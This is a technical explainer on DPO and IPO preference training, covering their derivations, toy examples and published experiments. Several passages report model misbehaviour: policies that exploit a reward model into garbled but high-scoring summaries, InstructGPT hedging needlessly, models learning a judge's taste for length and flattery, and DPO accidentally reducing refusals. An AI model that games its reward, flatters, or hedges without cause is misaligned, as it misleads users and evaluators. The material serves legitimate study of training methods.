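# Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and IPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

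## Three stages of training and what a preference pair adds

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled "better". Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a variant that uses the same pairs with a different formula. Developers use these methods on models that can already answer questions. In many published recipes, this step comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to reproduce example answers, and before reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. The middle step has a reputation for shaping a model's tone, its conciseness, and how readily it hedges or refuses. A common claim is that a model that skips it ends up capable but stylistically unrefined.

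All of this happens after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text, usually over 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert, who worked on the open models Zephyr, Tülu and Olmo, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was built from the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

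The policy is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible answers y to a prompt x. Each stage shifts this distribution using a different kind of information.

### Imitation

Take another prompt from Lambert's slides: explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. For SFT, someone writes a good answer, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens in turn, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

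L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t in the written answer. After enough examples the model answers questions where before it would have rambled on from them.

Only the probability of the demonstrated token appears in this formula. Suppose the written answer contains "rocket" and the model gives that word a probability of 40%. The loss is the same whether the other 60% goes to "spaceship", which would have been fine, or to "submarine", which would not. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, criticises the whole approach because its objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms. OpenAI's accompanying post, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, adds that a model trained to predict what a person would write may make things up when it is unsure. The person who wrote the moon answer knew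 what happened, and SFT pushes the model to write with the same assurance even if it lacks that knowledge.

SFT can teach style. A few thousand answers in short, plain sentences will move a model towards writing that way. But SFT has no means of singling out an answer as worse. A stiff, encyclopaedic account of the moon landing loses probability during SFT only because probabilities must sum to one, and it shares that loss with every other answer that nobody demonstrated.

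### Comparison

Lambert's slides contain two answers to the moon prompt. In the first, the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969" and astronauts collected samples before returning to Earth. In the second, people built a special rocket, and two astronauts walked around on the moon and came home safely to tell everyone about it. Both answers are true and almost the same length (28 and 26 words), but nearly anyone would choose the second for a child.

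The rule behind that choice is hard to write down. A ban on long words would strike out "astronauts", which appears in both answers. A readability formula would reward short sentences on any subject. Lambert explains that researchers turned to comparisons because people can easily judge many things that they cannot specify exactly. A preference pair records such a judgment as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, without requiring anyone to state the rule.

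The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score r(x, y). They fit it so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding a thousand to every score would not change the probability. A pair therefore shows which answer is better, but not whether either is good.

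The policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Because the reward model was trained on a limited set of comparisons, a policy optimised hard enough against it without a constraint will produce text that scores well but reads terribly. OpenAI's summarisation team deliberately over-optimised some policies. Given a post by a 28-year-old who wondered whether it was too late to start gymnastics, one policy produced a summary that opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

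The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model that is normally the one SFT produced. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

If the reference model splits its probability evenly between the two moon answers and the policy moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. If the policy puts 99% on an answer to which the reference model gave 1%, it is about 4.5. Sharpening a preference between answers that were already likely therefore increases the divergence much less than adopting an answer that was very unlikely. RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. DPO keeps the preference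 pairs, the reference model and β, but replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss that trains the policy directly.

The best-known early measurement of how much comparisons add to imitation comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers and used some 13,000 prompts with demonstrated answers for SFT. For another 33,000 prompts, the labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI then used 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest SFT-only model in about 73% of comparisons. Labellers who had contributed no training data ranked the models in much the same way,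 so the gain did not come only from fitting the tastes of the original 40.

The same work also shows that a model can learn bad habits from preference pairs. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the unpredictable factors, even though the pumpkin would explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, so labellers favoured answers that hedged and the reward model learned that preference. A model with calibrated caution would hedge only when the answer is in doubt. In the summarisation project, labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models came to write summaries of the longest length allowed. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the larger model's summaries to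 human-written ones from 70% to 65%, so most of the improvement was not due to length.

Both cases suggest that preference training moves style towards whatever the people or models labelling the pairs favour, rather than refining style in general. Labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which they considered high for such a complex task.

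### Checkable answers

The third kind of signal, used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from a program instead of a judge. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs code against tests. There is no reward model, so the policy has no learned score to exploit, although a careless check can still have loopholes.

The moon prompt gives a program nothing to check unless someone adds a condition. If the condition is a limit of thirty words, both answers pass and earn the same reward, so training favours neither. If the program checks for the year of the landing, the encyclopaedic answer passes and the one fit for a child fails. Both checks work as designed, but neither measures what makes one answer better for a six-year-old. Lambert's comparison of the two methods reflects this difference, with chat style as the example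 task for RLHF and mathematical reasoning for RLVR.

Tone can still change during RLVR. If correct solutions tend to be long and full of self-correction, the policy's outputs will become so too. The reward does not penalise this change, and a KL penalty, where developers use one, does not distinguish changes in tone from other changes to the policy.

### Measuring style

Claims about tone need a measurement, and the three in common use all have trouble with the qualities at issue here.

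AlpacaEval is the cheapest, with 805 fixed prompts. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as judge and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Changing the length of the answers can easily shift the win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model against its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be as detailed as possible.

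Their remedy is the length-controlled score, which papers usually report as AlpacaEval 2 LC. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the prompt is. Then they set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate to estimate what the judge would have chosen if the answers had been equally long. The baseline model's spread narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation with human voters' rankings also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Open models trained with RLHF dropped the most in rank, which fits the suspicion that some of their earlier success came from verbosity.

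The correction removes most of the penalty for a short answer but gives no credit for one. The instruction to be concise still lowered the baseline model's score by eight points. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also points out that the regression can separate length from quality only if a model has written some long answers and some short ones, which AlpacaEval does not check. If a model is always wordier than the baseline, its corrected score is an extrapolation.

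On Chatbot Arena, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and picks the better reply. The site turns many such votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Dubois and colleagues treat these ratings as the standard that AlpacaEval should approximate, but concede that internet users may attend more to surface features than to factual accuracy. This matters most for judging a model's caution, because a voter who doesn't know the answer to a question is poorly placed to reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know either.

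The last method is the "vibe test". A researcher types in a few dozen familiar prompts, reads the replies and forms an impression. The test is informal and hard to reproduce, but it reveals problems that a win rate doesn't show, such as a model opening every reply with a compliment.

Lambert notes that much of the feedback in "human feedback" now comes from AI, so a language model often picks the chosen answer in each training pair. When a model of the same kind also judges the benchmark, a higher score may mean that the policy writes better or that it has learned the judge's preferences for headings, length and reassurance, and the score alone doesn't show which. This problem affects most of the published numbers. The comparison is most useful when the evaluation relies on something the labelling model had no part in, such as human votes, a word count or a set of questions with known answers.

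### From InstructGPT to the three-stage recipe

In March 2022, InstructGPT set the pattern of SFT, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning against that model. Few groups outside the large companies could reproduce the reinforcement learning step. When the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, most open models described as aligned had gone through only SFT, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 6*. Nobody found data and settings that made DPO work well until that autumn, when Zephyr-Beta in October and Tülu 2 in November showed that a small team could do preference training. DPO then dominated open models through 2024. In November 2024, Tülu 3 added RLVR after DPO, which gave the three-stage recipe its familiar form of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. By Lambert's rough count, InstructGPT used about 10,000 instruction examples and 100,000 preference examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million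 of each. Since then, large-scale reinforcement learning has become central, and developers train many specialist models and merge them into one, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*.

This history complicates the claim about style. InstructGPT predates DPO by more than a year, yet its labellers preferred its style to that of the SFT model. Preferences also influenced its SFT stage, because Ouyang and colleagues used reward model scores to choose which SFT checkpoint to keep. Developers today can also bring in preferences by other means, such as running SFT on answers from a model that has already had preference training. A polished model with no DPO stage may therefore have had much preference training, and a rough one may have lacked other training besides DPO. This leaves open whether the DPO stage itself refines style or whether any training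 on preferences would do the same.

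## How DPO turns pairs of answers into a training signal

Under ideal conditions, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy, so DPO cannot teach a style that RLHF could not. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the DPO loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* by solving the RLHF objective analytically and rewriting the solution. In practice, DPO differs because it trains on a fixed set of answers and stops well before reaching the ideal policy.

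### From reward to loss

For each prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over answers y drawn from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is also an average over the policy's answers, so both terms fit inside one average. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

average, over y drawn from π, of log ( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

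The denominator is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. If these products summed to one over all answers, they would form a probability distribution, and the whole expression would be the KL divergence between π and that distribution. They don't, so the derivation divides them by their sum:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

This sum, the partition function, depends on the prompt but not on the policy, so dividing by it shifts the expression by a constant and leaves the best policy unchanged. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

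π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Before the division by Z(x), one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it was hard to use, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log ( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

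The rule for predicting labels from reward scores, σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Both rewards contain β · log Z(x), so the term cancels. Write Δ(y) for the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training:

Δ(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

The predicted probability of the label is then σ(β(Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected))), and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm, averaged over all pairs:

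L_DPO = − log σ( β(Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)) )

To compute the DPO loss, a developer runs both answers through the policy and the frozen reference model and adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens. The policy generates no text during training. Lambert's implementation takes four lines of code.

The product β · Δ(y) acts as a reward score, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. This constant affects neither the predicted labels nor the best policy.

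The gradient of the loss for one pair gives the direction of each training step:

∇L_DPO = − β · w · ( ∇log π(chosen | x) − ∇log π(rejected | x) )

w = σ( β(Δ(rejected) − Δ(chosen)) )

A training step moves against this gradient, combining an SFT step on the chosen answer with a reversed SFT step on the rejected one. The weight w is the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong label. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every Δ is zero and w is 0.5 for every pair. w falls to 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by two points of implicit reward and rises to 0.88 when it trails by two. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

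### A short answer against a long one

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, one short and one long. The reference model gives the short answer a probability of 0.2 and the long one 0.8, while 70% of raters prefer the short one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give a formula for the optimum of DPO or RLHF in such a case:

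log-odds of the short answer = log(0.2/0.8) + (1/β) · log(0.7/0.3) = −1.386 + 0.847/β

At β = 0.5 the short answer's probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.58, and at β = 0.1 to 0.999.

The gradient shows how training reaches this point. With 100 labels, 70 for the short answer and 30 for the long one, every label starts with a weight w of 0.5, so the total push is 35 towards the short answer and 15 towards the long one. As the short answer gains, w falls for the 70 labels and rises for the 30. The pushes balance at 21 each, when w is 0.3 for the 70 labels and 0.7 for the 30. The short answer then leads by 0.847 points of implicit reward. A smaller β requires a larger change in the policy to produce the same lead.

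The same formula gives the short answer's final probability for other label shares:

| Raters who prefer the short answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.95 | above 0.999 |

If raters are evenly split, the policy keeps the reference model's habits and still gives mostly long answers, rather than an even mix of styles. A small β also turns a modest majority preference into near-uniform behaviour. At β = 0.1, a style that 70% of raters prefer appears in 99.9% of the answers. This amplification may explain some of the consistent tone that people notice in preference-trained models.

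When all raters prefer the short answer, log(1/0) is infinite and the answer's optimal probability tends to 1 at any β, so β no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model. IPO addresses this problem with a finite target. The problem matters because most preference datasets contain one label per pair. Chen and colleagues warn against treating one rater's vote as evidence that all raters agree, but the loss for a single labelled pair is the same either way.

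Similar prompts reduce this problem. Suppose there are 1,000 different questions with one label each, and the short answer wins 700 times. If nothing in the questions predicts which kind of answer wins, the best a model can do without memorising the pairs is to learn a 70% preference for short answers. Adding 400 pairs that favour thorough answers makes the count 700 to 700 and removes that preference. If the questions do differ in a recognisable way, such as short answers winning on dates and long ones on explanations, the model can learn when to prefer each. With enough repetition it can also memorise individual pairs, and then each label again has the same effect as a unanimous vote.

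A preference dataset sets a trade-off between brevity and thoroughness even if nobody chose one. The shares of labels favouring brief and thorough answers determine which way training moves the model, β determines how far, and the SFT model is the starting point.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared it mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

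In the most controlled test, GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. Because the classifier was also the true reward, the team could plot reward against KL divergence from the reference model for 22 training runs. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL value, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly. DPO therefore optimised the objective the two methods share better in this test.

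To summarise Reddit posts, the team trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on human preferences that OpenAI had collected. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. SFT on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve on the starting model, which suggests that DPO's gain came from the contrast with the rejected summaries.

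GPT-4's judgements depended on its instructions. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. Under the simpler prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the team used the prompt that mentioned conciseness for its main results. When the same policies summarised news articles, which they had not trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

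The dialogue test was a weaker comparison with PPO. The team trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's collection of 170,000 dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. A publicly available PPO model did no better than the base model, so the team used a substitute for PPO that generated 128 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this substitute, and it was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's chosen answers.

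These results made DPO a credible replacement for PPO at small scale in 2023. They relied on win rates and reward scores, which do not show how the probabilities of the answers in the training pairs change.

### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the open models they tested, some trained with DPO and others with RLHF, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one validation set with known vote shares, the DPO versions of Zephyr and Tülu 2 both scored 42%, while perfect optimisation would have given about 99% at a typical β. Some of the gap comes from answer length, because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. Averaging over tokens raised the two scores to 54% and 53%, still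 little better than chance.

The team then tracked Pythia-2.8B through DPO training. When the loss on held-out pairs reached its minimum, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because training had widened the gap between the two answers in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

The weight w helps to explain this. It depends on how far each answer has moved since the start of training, and not on which answer is now more probable. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus that for the chosen one. Chen and colleagues prove that the model ranks the pair correctly only once its loss has fallen to

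− log σ(βc)

In the short-versus-long example, c is 1.386. At β = 0.1, the loss only has to fall from 0.693 to 0.626 before the short answer becomes more likely than the long one. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so small differences per token can add up to a much larger c. An average gap of 0.5 per token over 100 tokens makes c 50, and the loss must then fall to 0.007. By that point w has also fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so the pair hardly affects training.

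In Chen and colleagues' DPO run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Pushing a model to rank every pair correctly can damage the text it writes. Low ranking accuracy does not make a model bad, and Chen and colleagues do not propose ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Still, the low accuracy suggests that DPO strengthens tendencies the SFT model already has more readily than it reverses strong ones. Chen and colleagues recommend better reference models and new pairs written by the current policy.

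Even with better optimisation, the reference model would still have some influence. In the table above, 70% of raters prefer the short answer, yet at β = 1 the ideal policy still writes the long one 63% of the time. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, make this point about the DPO optimum in general and propose a remedy that needs no further training. At each step, their method looks at the tokens that are plausible under the DPO model and picks the one whose probability DPO has raised most relative to the SFT model. Across four models and six datasets, the resulting answers won between 60% and 99% of comparisons with answers the same DPO model produced by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. DPO had evidently taught these models preferences that greedy decoding did not fully express. The method requires running both the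 DPO model and the SFT model for every answer.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the change in the chosen answer's log-probability and the change in the rejected answer's. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 30, the loss is the same as if the chosen answer's had risen by 20 and the rejected answer's had not changed. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen answers' log-probability "likelihood displacement".

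This could not happen to the short answer in the example above, because the two answers shared all the probability. When there are more possible answers, the loss doesn't fix the total probability of these two, as Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. At β = 0.5, the optimum makes the short answer 1.36 times as probable as the long one. Probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42 satisfy that condition, but so do 0.058 and 0.042, with the remaining 90% on answers that nobody has labelled. The RLHF objective would score these policies differently, because it averages the reward and the KL penalty over the policy's own answers, which DPO never samples.

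Razin and colleagues used single-token replies to find out where the lost probability goes. Each prompt asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They first ran SFT on the preferred replies, then DPO on one prompt with one pair of replies. With "No" as the chosen reply and "Never" as the rejected one, OLMo-1B's probability for "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained probability.

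Displacement can also be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered its probability for "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" took its place.

The cause is how the model represents tokens. It stores a vector for each token and scores possible next tokens by how well their vectors line up with its current internal state. A DPO step that trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes that state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction removes much of what the two words share, presumably including the negation, and the remaining direction can favour "Yes".

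Full sentences can produce the same effect and make a model less cautious. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked which were refusals. Refusals were preferred to harmful answers, and a reward model broke ties. Both models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma.

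To find the responsible pairs, the team developed a similarity score. Let H(y) be the sum of the model's internal state vectors over the tokens of an answer. The score is

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − ‖H(chosen)‖²

which stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. High-scoring pairs caused the largest falls in the chosen answers' probability, while low-scoring pairs raised it. The team then adjusted the score for length, kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, and retrained. Refusal rates went up. Pairs that set a refusal against a harmful answer tended to score lower than pairs of two refusals, which fits the single-token results.

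In ordinary datasets, pairs with a high unadjusted score often have a rejected answer that is longer than the chosen one. The vectors in current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another, so each additional rejected token tends to raise the score. Pairs that reward brevity have a longer rejected answer by design, so they carry a higher risk of displacement. However, Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign in such settings.

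Training can make chosen answers less likely, and testing pairs one at a time may miss this. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. After one step on a collection of pairs, many chosen answers became less likely, because an update for one answer also changes the likelihood of related answers to other prompts.

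### Adding a likelihood term

A common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − α · (1/length) · log π(chosen | x)

α sets the strength of the new term, and "length" is the number of tokens in the chosen answer. This part of the loss increases when the chosen answer's probability falls. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, although filtering the pairs raised refusal rates further.

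The term can matter much more in long runs that compare several answers at once. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, started from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B. For each prompt they collected answers from 16 models, scored them with a reward model, and put the best eight in a good group and the worst eight in a bad group. They compared ordinary DPO, using one random answer from each group, with four losses that use all 16. Margin compares the groups' average implicit rewards. All-Pairs averages the DPO loss over all 64 pairs of a good and a bad answer. Softmax compares each good answer with a combined score for the bad ones that gives most weight to the highest. Multi-preference optimisation (MPO) raises the good group's share of the total score.

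The SFT checkpoint averaged 39.0 on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following. After 1,139 training steps at β = 2, the averages were:

| Loss | Without the likelihood term | With it (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise DPO | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Margin | 2.1 | 47.8 |
| MPO | 4.5 | 51.2 |
| All-Pairs | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| Softmax | 8.8 | 50.0 |

Without the term, training eventually collapsed with all four group losses. At 200 or 300 steps, these runs still scored between 42 and 46, well above the SFT checkpoint. The Margin run solved 74% of the problems on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, at step 200 and none at the end. The implicit reward of the chosen answers also fell sharply in the runs without the term, which is consistent with likelihood displacement.

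Pairwise DPO did not collapse on Olmo, and the term added less than three points. On Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, pairwise DPO lowered the average from 27.9 to 24.1 without the term and raised it to 31.3 with the term.

The experiment leaves the role of β unclear. Leng and colleagues tried values from 2 to 15 on these two models with the term, but without it they tried only 2, which holds the policy least tightly to the reference model. A larger β might have prevented some of the collapses. (These values are not comparable with the 0.1 in the earlier example, because this version of DPO divides each log-ratio by the answer's length.)

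Imitation alone does not account for the gains, since training only on the good answers brought Olmo to 42.7 at best, against 48.5 for pairwise DPO with the term. For pairwise DPO on Olmo, the term raised the final score on HumanEval+, a coding test, from 68.6 to 74.5 but lowered the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 34.0 to 29.9.

Plain DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, so a pair can be useful even if its chosen answer is mediocre. The likelihood term also trains the model to reproduce the chosen answer, including any faults that the rejected answer shares. If both answers in a pair are 500 words long, their contrast teaches the model little about length, but the likelihood term still trains it to write 500 words. The term could also make the model's tone worse, which none of the 15 benchmarks measures.

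## IPO: a bounded target in place of an open-ended one

The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as long as the gap between the two answers keeps growing, so training on that pair has no natural end point. IPO gives the gap a finite target. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced IPO as one case of a broader objective, which also explains why DPO runs into trouble when all the labels agree. (An unrelated method from 2025, implicit preference optimisation, has the same abbreviation.)

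### Two choices of Ψ

RLHF and DPO both assume that reward scores can stand in for comparisons. Azar and colleagues work with the comparisons directly. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers answer y to answer y′. For each prompt, they look for the policy π that maximises

average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy writes y, while y′ comes from a fixed source μ, such as the model that wrote the answers in the dataset. Ψ can be any function that never decreases as p rises, and τ plays the part that β plays in DPO. They call this Ψ-preference optimisation. The best policy is always

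π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) / τ )

DPO corresponds to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between two reward scores. Averaging over y′ leaves the reward of y minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective. IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, so the reward for an answer is its win rate against answers from μ.

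Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising an answer's support from 50% to 73% adds one point of log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. DPO's KL penalty therefore restrains the model less as preferences approach unanimity. IPO uses the win rate instead, which cannot exceed 1, so its penalty always has some effect.

Collecting a few more labels per pair does not remove the problem. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time.

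In principle RLHF has the same weakness, since a reward model fitted perfectly to unanimous labels would also produce infinite scores. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so its scores stay moderate and the policy stays closer to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. Early stopping, which the developers of Olmo 3 later used, can provide some of the same protection.

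### The squared loss

With h = Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected), the same gap that appears in the DPO loss, IPO minimises

L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2τ) )²

The factor of two comes from counting every labelled pair in both orders. With the chosen answer first, the gap is h and its target is 1/τ. With the rejected answer first, the gap is −h and its target is zero. The value of h that best fits both is halfway between 0 and 1/τ, at 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 this target is 5, so the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one should be about 148 times their value under the reference model.

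As the gap h grows, the force with which DPO pushes the answers apart shrinks towards zero but never changes direction. At β = 0.1, DPO pushes with 76% of its initial force when h = 5 and 54% when h = 10. At τ = 0.1, IPO exerts no force when h = 5, and when h = 10 it pulls the answers back together as hard as it first pushed them apart.

Tang, Guo and colleagues treat both losses as members of one family, in which each method applies a different convex function to the gap. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), another member, raises h until it reaches 1/τ but does not lower it if it goes higher.

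### The short answer again

In the earlier example, the reference model gives the short answer a probability of 0.2, and 70% of raters prefer it to the long one. Suppose again that there are 100 labels. Seventy of them set a target of +1/(2τ) for the short answer's lead, and thirty set a target of −1/(2τ). A squared loss settles on the average:

shift in log-odds = (0.7 − 0.3) / (2τ) = 0.2/τ

If all raters prefer the short answer, the shift is 0.5/τ. At τ = 0.1, the shift is 2 for the 70% majority and 5 for unanimity, which raises the short answer's probability to about 0.65 and 0.97 respectively. With DPO at β = 0.1, the probability was 0.999 for the 70% majority and tends to 1 for unanimity.

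That comparison is biased towards IPO, because τ and β are not on the same scale. Near an even split, log-odds rise four times as fast as the preference probability, so DPO needs a β of about 0.4 to move the policy as little as IPO does at τ = 0.1. The following table sets β to 0.42, the value at which both methods give the same result for a 70% majority.

| Raters who prefer the short answer | DPO, β = 0.42 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
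|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 99% | above 0.999 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.97 |

The ideal policies under DPO and IPO differ substantially only when raters are nearly unanimous. When raters split on a matter of taste, such as brevity against thoroughness, the two policies are almost identical once the settings match. A developer who wants to keep a mix of styles can get it from either loss by choosing a larger β or τ.

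The bound is a drawback there. Suppose one answer gives the right date for a battle, the other gives the wrong one, and every rater prefers the right one. If the SFT model gives the right date only 1% of the time, IPO at τ = 0.1 raises this to 60%. Halving τ raises it above 99%, but because τ applies to all preferences, this also raises the probability of the short answer in the taste example from 65% to 93%. DPO would in theory avoid this trade-off, since a unanimous preference overrides the reference model at any β while a split one does not.

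That advantage disappears if the model memorises single labels, because each one then counts as a unanimous vote. IPO stops earlier, but it does not recover the split either. The short answer's probability goes to 0.97 if the memorised label favours it and to 0.002 if the label favours the long answer.

### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed options, with no prompt or language model. The first problem has two options. The reference policy picks each half the time, and everyone prefers the first option. DPO's optimum gives that option a probability of 1 at every τ, while IPO's gives it 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1.

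They then trained policies on three comparisons among three options: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. Each run lasted 18,000 training steps and was repeated with ten random seeds. DPO always moved all the probability to a, however strong the regularisation. IPO's result depended on τ, as intended. For these comparisons, its loss is lowest when the probabilities for a, b and c are 45%, 32% and 23% if τ is 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% if τ is 0.1.

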